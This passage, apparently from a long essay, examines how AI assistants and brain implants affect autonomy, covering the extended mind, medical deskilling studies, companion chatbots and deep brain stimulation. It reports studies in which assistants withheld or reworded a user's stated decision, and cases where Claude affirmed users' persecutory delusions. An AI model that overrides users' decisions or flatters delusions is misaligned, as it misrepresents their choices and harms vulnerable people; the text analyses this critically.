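The writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues is more worrying for autonomy than its small effect suggests. The assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence, whereas influence from good arguments would be expected to build up as they read more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues think the influence was at least partly subconscious, and they consider the possibility that people infer what they believe from what they find themselves writing. People who mistake an assistant's opinion for their own have no reason to ask for its evidence or look up its claims later, as they could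 in a debate with an AI.

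## Reliance on AI assistants and the loss of skill and judgement

Someone who takes an AI assistant's opinion for her own has already begun, in a small way, to merge with it. Merging with software is a matter of degree and does not require a brain implant. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, places the relations between people and AI on a spectrum from "Separated" to "Merged". Everyday reliance belongs towards the "Separated" end. A woman who has a chatbot draft her emails can close the window whenever she likes, but the software may be doing a growing share of the thinking she used to do herself.

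Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to an external tool or another person. A shopping list is a simple, harmless example. Some philosophers think such a tool can become part of a person's mind, which would make it much more serious for someone else to control the tool.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would probably call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that turning it on the screen should also count as thinking, because location alone shouldn't matter.

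Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions in the same way that Inga's memory guides hers.

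They name four features of the case that make this plausible:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial. They are unsure about the fourth, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

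*Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) calls the idea of the extended mind arbitrary, and compares mental states spread beyond a brain to the US government having a migraine. The comparison is a little unfair, because a migraine is an experience, and Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside a person. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because "cognition" can be defined as widely or narrowly as one likes. But much of the ethical concern remains even if the mind doesn't extend beyond the brain. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. Tearing a page out of Otto's notebook would be a serious wrong even if the notebook isn't part of his mind.

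### When the notebook rewrites its entries

Suppose Otto's daughter replaces his notebook with an AI assistant on his phone. A company owns the assistant and runs it on its own servers. To keep Otto's notes tidy, the software merges duplicates and rewrites entries that don't fit the rest. Otto records that he has decided to stop lending money to his nephew. He has lent his nephew money every few months for years, so the software changes the entry to "no loans to nephew until spring". In April, Otto reads the entry and sends his nephew money.

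The assistant still has three of the four features that made the notebook look like part of Otto's mind. He consults it constantly, he can search it faster than he could turn pages, and he trusts what he reads, as he always did. An occasional loss of signal doesn't matter much, since Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. The fourth feature was that Otto had endorsed what the notebook contained, and he never endorsed the new sentence.

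If that feature isn't needed, Otto now believes he only meant to pause the loans, and a company can change his beliefs without giving him a reason or even getting him to read anything, which would be a loss of authenticity. If the feature is needed, the new entry isn't his belief, but he acts on it as though it were, which would be a loss of agency. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information in a tampered notebook, and deliberately leave the question open. They also point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, so memories in the head aren't perfectly safe either. But the surgeon would have to operate on people one at a time, whereas the company can alter millions of users' notes with one update.

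Yang's letter experiments are the closest real parallel. In another of his tests, six language models each helped an imaginary founder plan to list a company on the stock market. After ten turns, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 carried out the decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 provided one that turned the decision into a pause, a delay or a plan to list later. Yang designed the scenario to create this conflict, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. He also tested histories within one long conversation, not memory that lasts for months.

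People may not feel pressure when it does happen. In the follow-up study, participants rated how much the assistant had tried to change their minds at 2.37 on a seven-point scale if they had received the wrong letter, and 2.57 if they had received the right one.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a language model isn't part of a careful user's mind, because she doesn't automatically endorse what it produces. The model is "consulted, not extended". If this is right, an assistant comes closest to being part of a user's mind when she has stopped checking it. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment about the extended mind, could fairly safely trust his notebook without checking it because only he wrote in it, but an assistant's answers aren't written by its user.

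### What remains without the tool

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* defines a cognitive extender without requiring automatic endorsement. An extender is something outside the person that is coupled to her closely enough to improve her thinking, and she loses at least that improvement when it is removed. A translation program extends a translator if she works through the text with it, giving it the easy sentences, translating herself the ones she expects it to get wrong, and correcting its mistakes. She may then do better than she or the program could alone. Sending the program a whole novel is outsourcing, and learning new turns of phrase from the result is ordinary learning.

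The words "or more" in the definition cover atrophy. Suppose the translator gets 60 sentences in 100 right unaided and 90 with the program. If she loses the program after a year and drops to 45 rather than 60, she has lost some of her original ability as well as the program's help. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[∅] for the person without her extender. They locate the safety problem there because the translator and the program may work well together until the program fails.

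They wrote before chatbots were in wide use, but they expected that future extenders, unlike a pen, would build a model of each user and adapt to it. They warn that an extender that tracks someone's habits to help her think could become a sophisticated means of surveillance and manipulation.

### Doctors who go back to working unaided

Measuring the loss of skill requires comparing how well people perform without AI before and after a period of using it, and some of the best attempts come from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of clinical abilities that doctors already had, because automation leaves them with less independent practice. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

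*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before or after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

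The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of its original value. Summaries often call this a fall of 6%, which is misleading. It also doesn't mean that the doctors missed 21% more tumours, because the rate counts examinations in which they found at least one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be fairly small. The examinations were not assigned at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, particularly if doctors tended to use the AI for certain kinds of patient once they had it.

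A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

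| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI seemed to help the less experienced doctors without eroding their skills. They found more while they had it, and their results afterwards were about the same as at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

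The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma after the AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The measures differ slightly, but a modest loss of skill would fit both results. The Norwegian doctors also worked unaided for the whole last phase, so they may have recovered any skill they had lost. An editorial on a further study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results reassuring. Doctors could well lose some skill this way, but the evidence for a large loss is weak.

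### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. It can cause harm even while the tool is still available. Research in aviation and similar settings, mostly on systems without AI, found that it leads people to overlook problems because the system didn't flag them, or to follow wrong advice.

In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes, but attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference. The effect of effort is more useful to know because designers can change how much effort a correction takes. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and correcting it takes five, more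 errors will get through, even when users are careful and capable. The stakes in labelling are low, though, and a pharmacist checking a dose might make the extra effort.

Another often-cited result comes from a survey of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more tended to score much lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. A statistical model linked the two through cognitive offloading. This is weak evidence that AI damages critical thinking, because people rated their own habits instead of taking a reasoning test. The survey also doesn't show whether AI use made people less critical or whether less critical people use more AI, and including offloading as an intermediate step in the model doesn't resolve this.

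### Companions and emotional dependence

People can come to rely on a chatbot for company as well as for answers. Companion chatbots are designed for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner, and some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity, followed by passing the time and reducing stress. Emotional dependence is much stronger than fondness and involves craving, submission and self-deception. It affects autonomy because a dependent person may be unable to stop using the chatbot even if she thinks she should.

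The evidence on AI companions is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, at least for a while. One of the few studies to follow people over time found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. These findings can all be true. Lonely people probably use companions more, so heavy users would be lonelier on average even if the chatbots helped them a little. An average effect of zero could also hide harm to a minority and benefits to others.

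ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion, but OpenAI reported from its own platform data that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. These figures are based on what people type and aren't diagnoses. They also can't establish whether ChatGPT's design caused the attachment, or what these people would have turned to without it.

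### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has looked for a wider range of harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In the paper's example of the last, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write to the planners for her, and the letter fails to express her position.

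Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. On the action scale, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe.

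Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for value judgements and actions were rarer. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner, got complete messages with emojis, along with instructions on how many hours to wait, and apparently sent the messages unchanged.

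The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or steps taken on a false belief. They found that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and they found distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". No conversation showed a distorted value judgement taking hold, but one would expect that even if it happened often, because a person whose values have shifted has nothing to regret. Most people don't return to a chatbot to report how things turned out, so the other two figures are probably too low.

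The measurements may overstate or understate the risk. Models from the same company rated the conversations, and although more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, one level is a large difference on a four-level scale. Each rating also covers a single conversation, so a year of asking for one small decision every day would look harmless. The potential for harm may also never lead to actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the power a doctor has over a patient, which usually does the patient good.

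Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. The share of such conversations among those users submitted as feedback seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people sending feedback may have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

### Reports of delusion

Journalists have described isolated cases of people who became psychotic, or killed themselves, after long exchanges with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations that fit these accounts. Users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users then returned with more elaborate suspicions. Training that rewards agreement would make such replies more likely.

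*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses the idea of AI extenders to describe such cases as distributed delusions, which arise in the exchange between person and chatbot rather than in the person's head alone. This may describe the conversations well, but it is a philosophical argument, so it can't show how often such delusions occur or whether the person would have become deluded without the chatbot.

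Evidence on whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis is poor. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about half a million people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. But some people would be in crisis in any week without chatbots, and the figure means little unless we know how many. People with existing vulnerabilities also seem to use AI more heavily, so heavy use and delusion would be linked even if chatbots had no effect. There is no clear evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were previously well. It is much more plausible that they worsen delusions in people who are already vulnerable, because a chatbot may agree with a delusion that a friend would probably question.

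### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

People have handed mental work to tools for thousands of years. We use writing for much of what we once had to remember and calculators for arithmetic, and few of us would give up either to regain the old skills. Clark and Chalmers treat long multiplication on paper as an ordinary way of thinking. It's fair to ask why AI assistants should be different.

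For many tasks, people who lose a skill by relying on an AI assistant aren't disempowered. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing this skill doesn't disempower them, because they didn't need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The same goes for someone who forgets how to format a spreadsheet because an assistant does it.

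But a calculator gives 408 for 17 × 24 whoever uses it or made it, and anyone who doubts the answer can check it on another calculator. If Ruth asks an assistant whether to go back to the food bank, she can't confirm the answer with a second device. The answer may depend on what the software has stored about her and how the company trained it last month. She is also delegating a judgement about how to live, which matters much more to her autonomy than arithmetic does.

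An assistant that proposes the next sentence takes over some of the organising that a writer does when working with pen and paper. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes pen and paper as a support for memory and tinkering, with the writer remaining at the centre and organising the work.

People who lose a skill may become worse at checking the machine's work, but they don't necessarily lose that ability entirely. Many people who can't cook can still tell when soup is too salty. The users who regretted their messages could tell that the words weren't theirs, though only after sending them.

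### Delegation that a person can take back

Otto will never get his memory back, and he depends on his notebook completely. This doesn't make him less autonomous, since he couldn't get to the museum without it. So dependence can't be the whole problem. It matters more whether a person can take back what she has delegated and, if she can't, who controls the thing she depends on.

Suppose Helen lets an AI assistant answer her routine emails. At first she can easily stop, because she reads the replies before they go out, writes well enough herself, and has her old messages in her own account. After five years she no longer reads the replies, writing to a difficult colleague makes her anxious, and the assistant's provider holds the only record of what she has promised to whom. She can still cancel the subscription, but cancelling would disrupt her life so badly that she is unlikely to do it.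 She may also have no reason to consider it, because she no longer sees what the assistant writes.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that developers build extenders so that people can remove them without being disabled by the loss. They want certifiers to pay particular attention to what happens when an extender changes or stops working. For Helen, this might mean an assistant that lets her export her records and regularly leaves some of the writing to her. Some researchers have suggested "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests how its staff cope without the AI, and she could do the same at home for a week. A drill would show whether she can still write the emails, but it would be less likely to show whether her judgement about what to promise people has changed.

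Otto's aid can't be removed without harming him, so he needs another kind of protection. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission, or take part of it away because she can no longer pay. It would also help to follow Yang's recommendation that an assistant should tell the user, outside the document, when it departs from what they decided, and get their explicit approval. In his experiment, however, asking first made participants less likely to send their letter: 88.3% sent it when the assistant simply wrote it, but only 60.7% did when it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view.

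Delegation can also protect a skill. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn how his project worked and told an assistant at the outset not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant reminded him of the rule and declined, which delighted him. He had set the rule himself, for his own reasons, but if he had changed his mind and the assistant had still refused, the software would have been controlling him.

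Reliance on an AI is hardest to revoke for people who are emotionally dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues' most severe category of reliance includes users who write that they can't get through the day without the AI. Such a person may still have all her skills and could delete the app in seconds, so export tools and drills would help her little. She would probably need other people to turn to, but she has lost them if the chatbot has replaced her friends.

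## What brain implants can do to a person's control over their actions

Paul cannot move his arms, and his brain implant is his only way to pick up a cup, so he cannot give it up as easily as Helen can cancel her email assistant. The implant is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain, or does both. A BCI can give a paralysed person much more control over his life, but it also means that software helps carry out his decisions, and stimulation can affect how he makes them.

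### From brain signal to movement

Nerve cells communicate by small electrical pulses. Electrodes inside the brain can pick up the pulses of individual cells, while electrodes on or just outside the brain's surface pick up the combined activity of many. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses a cap of electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery, but its signal is much fainter and more blurred.

Software then has to work out what the person is trying to do, which engineers call decoding. Paul first spends some time trying to move his arm left or right on instruction while a computer records his brain activity. A machine-learning program looks for patterns that go with each attempt. Suppose it finds one cell that fires more when he tries to move left and another that fires more when he tries to move right. A very simple decoder might calculate

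velocity = 0.1 × (right cell's rate − left cell's rate)

If the left cell fires 30 times a second and the right cell 20 times, the result is −1, and the robotic arm moves left. Paul watches the arm and adjusts what he is trying to do. Real decoders use many more signals. Some also consider where the movement was already heading, so they involve some guesswork even before engineers add a system that predicts the user's goal.

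Some implants stimulate the brain through electrodes, delivering pulses that change the activity of nearby cells. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment mainly for Parkinson's disease, a doctor usually chooses the settings and the device keeps to them. A closed-loop or "adaptive" device also records brain activity and turns the stimulation up or down in response. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in 2025.

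### What implants could do by late 2026

In 2026 China's medical regulator approved an implant called NEO for people who can't grasp because of spinal cord injuries. According to People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, surgeons place the coin-sized device outside the membrane that covers the brain. It decodes attempts to grasp and drives an air-powered glove that closes the person's fingers. The newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, reports that all the trial participants improved to some degree. One man picked up a cup and drank from it for the first time since his injury, and after more rehabilitation he wrote "thank you" by hand. The article mentions no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the training that went with the implant.

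The American company Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a study meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants so far. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) points out that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, and that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or for how long. The trial may be open to people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. Neuralink's first participant with ALS, Bradford Smith, can type using brain signals alone. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that he said the implant had given him "freedom, hope, and faster communication".

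Other devices are at an earlier stage. Paradromics makes an implant that turns intended speech into text or sound. In October 2026, it announced that the FDA would let it recruit across the US for an early feasibility study. ABILITY Neurotech (2026) has permission to begin its first long-term implant study in the Netherlands. UC Davis describes a robotic-arm system that decodes people's intended movements for weeks without recalibration, but its developers have not yet tested it in a home.

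These devices mostly read from the brain, so they mainly affect agency, by letting people carry out choices that paralysis had blocked. Nothing in these reports suggests that the devices change what people want.

### Who moved the arm

Paul has water on his left and coffee on his right. Let −1 stand for left and +1 for right. One simple way to share control is to take a weighted average:

movement = w × (user's signal) + (1 − w) × (AI's guess)

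Suppose Paul's decoded signal is −1, the AI system's guess is +1, and his weight w is 0.4. The result is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2, so the arm moves slowly to the right and brings him the coffee. When the two signals are equally strong but opposite, the arm moves in the direction of Paul's signal only if his weight is above 0.5.

The value −1 doesn't show that the machine acted and Paul didn't, because it is only the decoder's estimate from his brain activity and may be wrong. Suppose that he wants each drink equally often, that his decoded signal is right 70% of the time and the AI's guess 90% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 reaches, the signal and the guess will disagree about 34 times. The AI will be right in 27 of those cases and Paul's signal in 7. An arm that always follows the AI will get him the wrong drink 10 times in 100, compared with 30 times if it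 follows his signal.

On average, Paul gets what he wants more often when the software can overrule him. He still has reason to object to the seven reaches where it overruled a correct signal, though he may not be able to tell these from ordinary errors. A button or a reliable "stop" signal would help him more than a slightly higher weight, because he could use it whenever the arm went the wrong way, whatever the cause.

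This analysis assumes that Paul wanted a particular drink. In the original example he started to reach before he had decided, so there was no intention for the software to get right or wrong. If it guessed coffee because he usually has coffee, his past habits determined the choice. The software may then record another coffee and be more likely to guess coffee next time, although he might have chosen water if the arm had waited. He may also sincerely say that he chose the coffee, like the people in the Lund experiment who explained why they had picked a face they hadn't picked. This hardly matters for one cup, but if the same software also opens his messages and answers his door, it could end up making many small decisions that he believes are his.

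Yuste, Goering and colleagues (2017), in *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*, imagine a more serious case. A paralysed man is annoyed with the researchers running his trial, and his robotic arm then crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for what he says must have been a malfunction, but wonders whether his annoyance played a part. Most people sometimes feel like smashing something but stop themselves. A decoder that reacted to an early or half-formed impulse would leave less time to do so, and it would be unfair to treat the result as an ordinary deliberate act. A record of the decoded signal and the software's contribution could help establish what the arm responded to, but not whether the man would have stopped himself.

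### An AI copilot

In 2025, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested shared control with an EEG cap instead of an implant. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to targets on a screen and used a robotic arm to move blocks on a table. One AI "copilot" helped steer the cursor, and another used a camera to help move the blocks.

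The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the number of successful attempts to pick up a single block and put it on its target.

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
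| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

With the copilot, the paralysed man could also move four blocks in a prescribed order in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives his success rate on this longer task as 93%, compared with 10 out of 32 for single blocks. Being able to correct mistakes probably explains much of the difference. In the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again, while a single-block attempt ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement.

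The review reports that the copilot raised the rate at which the paralysed man hit targets with the cursor 3.9-fold, and the others' rate 2.1-fold. These are large gains, but the researchers chose people whose brain signals they could decode. Two other paralysed volunteers took part for a day, but their signals weren't clear enough when they tried to move their legs. The researchers didn't test any other movements with paralysed volunteers.

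The copilot picked up or set down a block automatically whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of an available block or target. This seems no more troubling than the way a healthy hand works, since few people decide how far to bend each finger around a cup. Choosing which block to pick up is different from controlling the grip. In some early trials, the software also took account of the direction the user was steering, and it once picked up the wrong block, which the participant could correct. But the researchers had told the vision software to look for small cubes and crosses, so the copilot could help only with goals they had thought of.

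Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying such a device could let paralysed people do daily tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. For many users, the right comparison is between the device and a caregiver, who also guesses what the user wants, sometimes wrongly, and may be harder to overrule than a machine.

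More help isn't always better, though. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a trade-off between the user's control and the device's sensor-based actions. At the lowest level of sharing, the device only passes sensor information to the user, and at the highest it is partly autonomous. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, says that giving the machine more autonomy can greatly reduce the user's workload. But Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, warn that highly automated systems reduce users' sense of empowerment. Their system for a shared kitchen offers assisted steering, shared control and full automation. Paul might want full automation when he is thirsty and tired, and much less help when he is painting. If he can choose the level, accepting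 the machine's help is his own decision.

### Decoders that finish words

A speech decoder predicts words from the brain activity produced when someone tries to speak. Many decoders combine this brain signal with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it.

Suppose Paul tries to say "I'd like a bat". His brain signal fits "bat" 1.5 times as well as "bath", but the language model rates "bath" as 50 times as likely after "I'd like a". Combining the two gives odds of 50 to 1.5, or about 33 to 1, in favour of "bath", so the decoder assigns a probability of about 97% to the wrong word.

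The language model usually helps, because people mostly say expected things. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports that an implant decoded the attempted speech of a man whom ALS had left very hard to understand, with 97.5% of the words correct. For someone in his position, the gain in agency far outweighs a few wrong words.

The errors follow a pattern because a language model tends to turn unusual words into common ones, so jokes, nicknames and odd opinions are most at risk. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, slanted suggestions changed people's stated views, and Paul might depend on a decoder for every sentence. His risk is still lower than that comparison suggests, as long as the language model only chooses among words that fit his brain signal. The risk is greater if the software starts completing whole sentences for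 him. In either case, he should be able to see the words and reject them before a synthetic voice reads them out.

### Choosing between movement and judgement

Stimulation can affect the person making the choices as well as the actions that follow. Most of the evidence comes from DBS, because far more people have had it than implants like Paul's. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen, 2016) puts the number of DBS patients over the previous 25 years at more than 100,000.

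*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation made him manic three years after surgeons implanted the electrodes. He had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. No setting let him both move and think clearly. According to a later account by Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the gap between the two states had narrowed as the disease progressed.

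The patient could live in a nursing home with the brain stimulation off, clear-headed but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, able to move but manic. When it was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide. He chose to have it on and, as he wished, was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

His choice was autonomous in the sense that he understood both options and picked one, but he used his competence to choose a life without it. It's hard to fault the doctors for respecting his choice, since being unable to leave one's bed is also a severe loss of agency. He would presumably have made the same choice while manic, which made matters easier. If the two choices had differed, the one he made while clear-headed would have deserved more weight, because only then could he weigh the consequences of both options, not because he was more real in that state.

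Nobody could find a standpoint of Ruth's own that her changed values hadn't affected. With DBS, doctors can sometimes get closer to such a standpoint by turning the stimulation down and asking the patient again. For the Dutch patient, this brought back severe symptoms, so it is not something to do casually. It also doesn't always work. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient whose mania continued long after the stimulation stopped.

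Some patients don't notice changes in their own behaviour, so a doctor who asks only the patient can miss them. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania. Both were moving much better and complained of no side effects, but their families reported harmful behaviour. Adjusting the stimulation settings resolved it.

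Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, explain why this matters for consent. The effects of a pill wear off, so people who take one every day often decide whether to continue when the effects are weak. DBS often runs continuously until someone decides to stop it, so patients tend to judge the treatment while it is affecting them. Their approval is weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason as Ruth's approval of her new ambitions.

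### How often stimulation changes a person

These cases are weak evidence of how common such changes are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists were treating personality change as an established effect of DBS without good evidence. According to Pugh and colleagues' summary of the review, only 12.5% of the first-hand studies provided significant evidence of a link between DBS and changes in personality, identity, autonomy or the sense of self. None of the eight studies that investigated such changes had a control group.

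Even if a change is real, the stimulation might not have caused it directly. Someone who has organised her marriage around her illness may struggle when the illness recedes, and her husband may find her more assertive than he remembers. The title of a well-known interview study by Agid and colleagues says that the doctor is happy and the patient less so. Patients can move better and still feel they no longer fit into their own lives.

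*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2015 study, compared 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients rated themselves lower on persistence, and their relatives rated them as acting with less forethought, even though the patients were taking less of their dopamine medication, which can itself make people impulsive. But the study had no comparison group, and it used several questionnaires, which makes chance differences more likely. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the field's general weaknesses.

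Switching deep brain stimulation (DBS) on and off in a trial can't always show what caused a change in personality. Pugh and colleagues consider a patient whose symptoms improve and whose personality changes when the device is on, and both effects disappear when it is off. The stimulation may have changed her personality directly, or the relief from her symptoms may have changed it. To tell which, researchers would need patients who had improved just as much without DBS, but there are few of them because DBS is typically a last resort.

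Pugh and colleagues agree that changes are relatively rare, but think a change's moral importance matters more than its cause. That seems right when a patient is deciding whether to have the operation. The cause matters more when she wants something done about a change. If current is reaching neighbouring tissue, her doctors may be able to redirect it, but new settings won't do much if her marriage is in trouble because it depended on her being ill.

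### Mind control and blunter kinds of influence

Kozai (2026) argues in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* that brain stimulation is currently far too crude for a company or government to use an implant to put thoughts into someone's head, as some people fear. When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand, people may feel buzzing at one electrode, tapping at the next and cooling at another, and the researchers have to ask which it was. Stimulating the visual area produces spots of light that don't combine into a picture. Kozai compares this to sending an electric charge through all the wires in an office building, where everyone would notice that something had happened but nobody would receive a meaningful message.

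He argues that creating a convincing artificial world for all the senses would take millions of electrodes, which would need so much space that surgeons would have to damage or remove most of the brain. Researchers can't yet produce the picture of a face, so they are surely a long way from producing a belief about a politician or a wish to buy a particular car.

But an imprecise influence can still be powerful. The Dutch patient ended up in serious debt even though his electrodes didn't give him any specific belief about money. Alcohol, similarly, can readily lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, without directing them to any particular act. Someone who could make a person more impulsive might rely on ordinary advertising to steer what that person does. There is no evidence that anyone has used an implant this way, and doing so would require access to the device's settings.

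Closed-loop devices could change people without anyone intending it. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the interviewed researchers raised effects on personality and identity. One worried about manipulation through DBS, "either inadvertently or maliciously". If a future device for depression learned its settings by trial and error to maximise the patient's mood ratings, it would have an influence incentive much like that of Ruth's video app. A hypomanic patient may rate her mood very highly, so the device could learn to keep her hypomanic, and her ratings would make the treatment look successful. A device that only responds to a brain signal linked to stiffness, within limits set by a doctor, is far less able to do this. Developers of learning devices could keep similar limits and, if the patient agrees, add reports from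 relatives.

### Special rights over the brain

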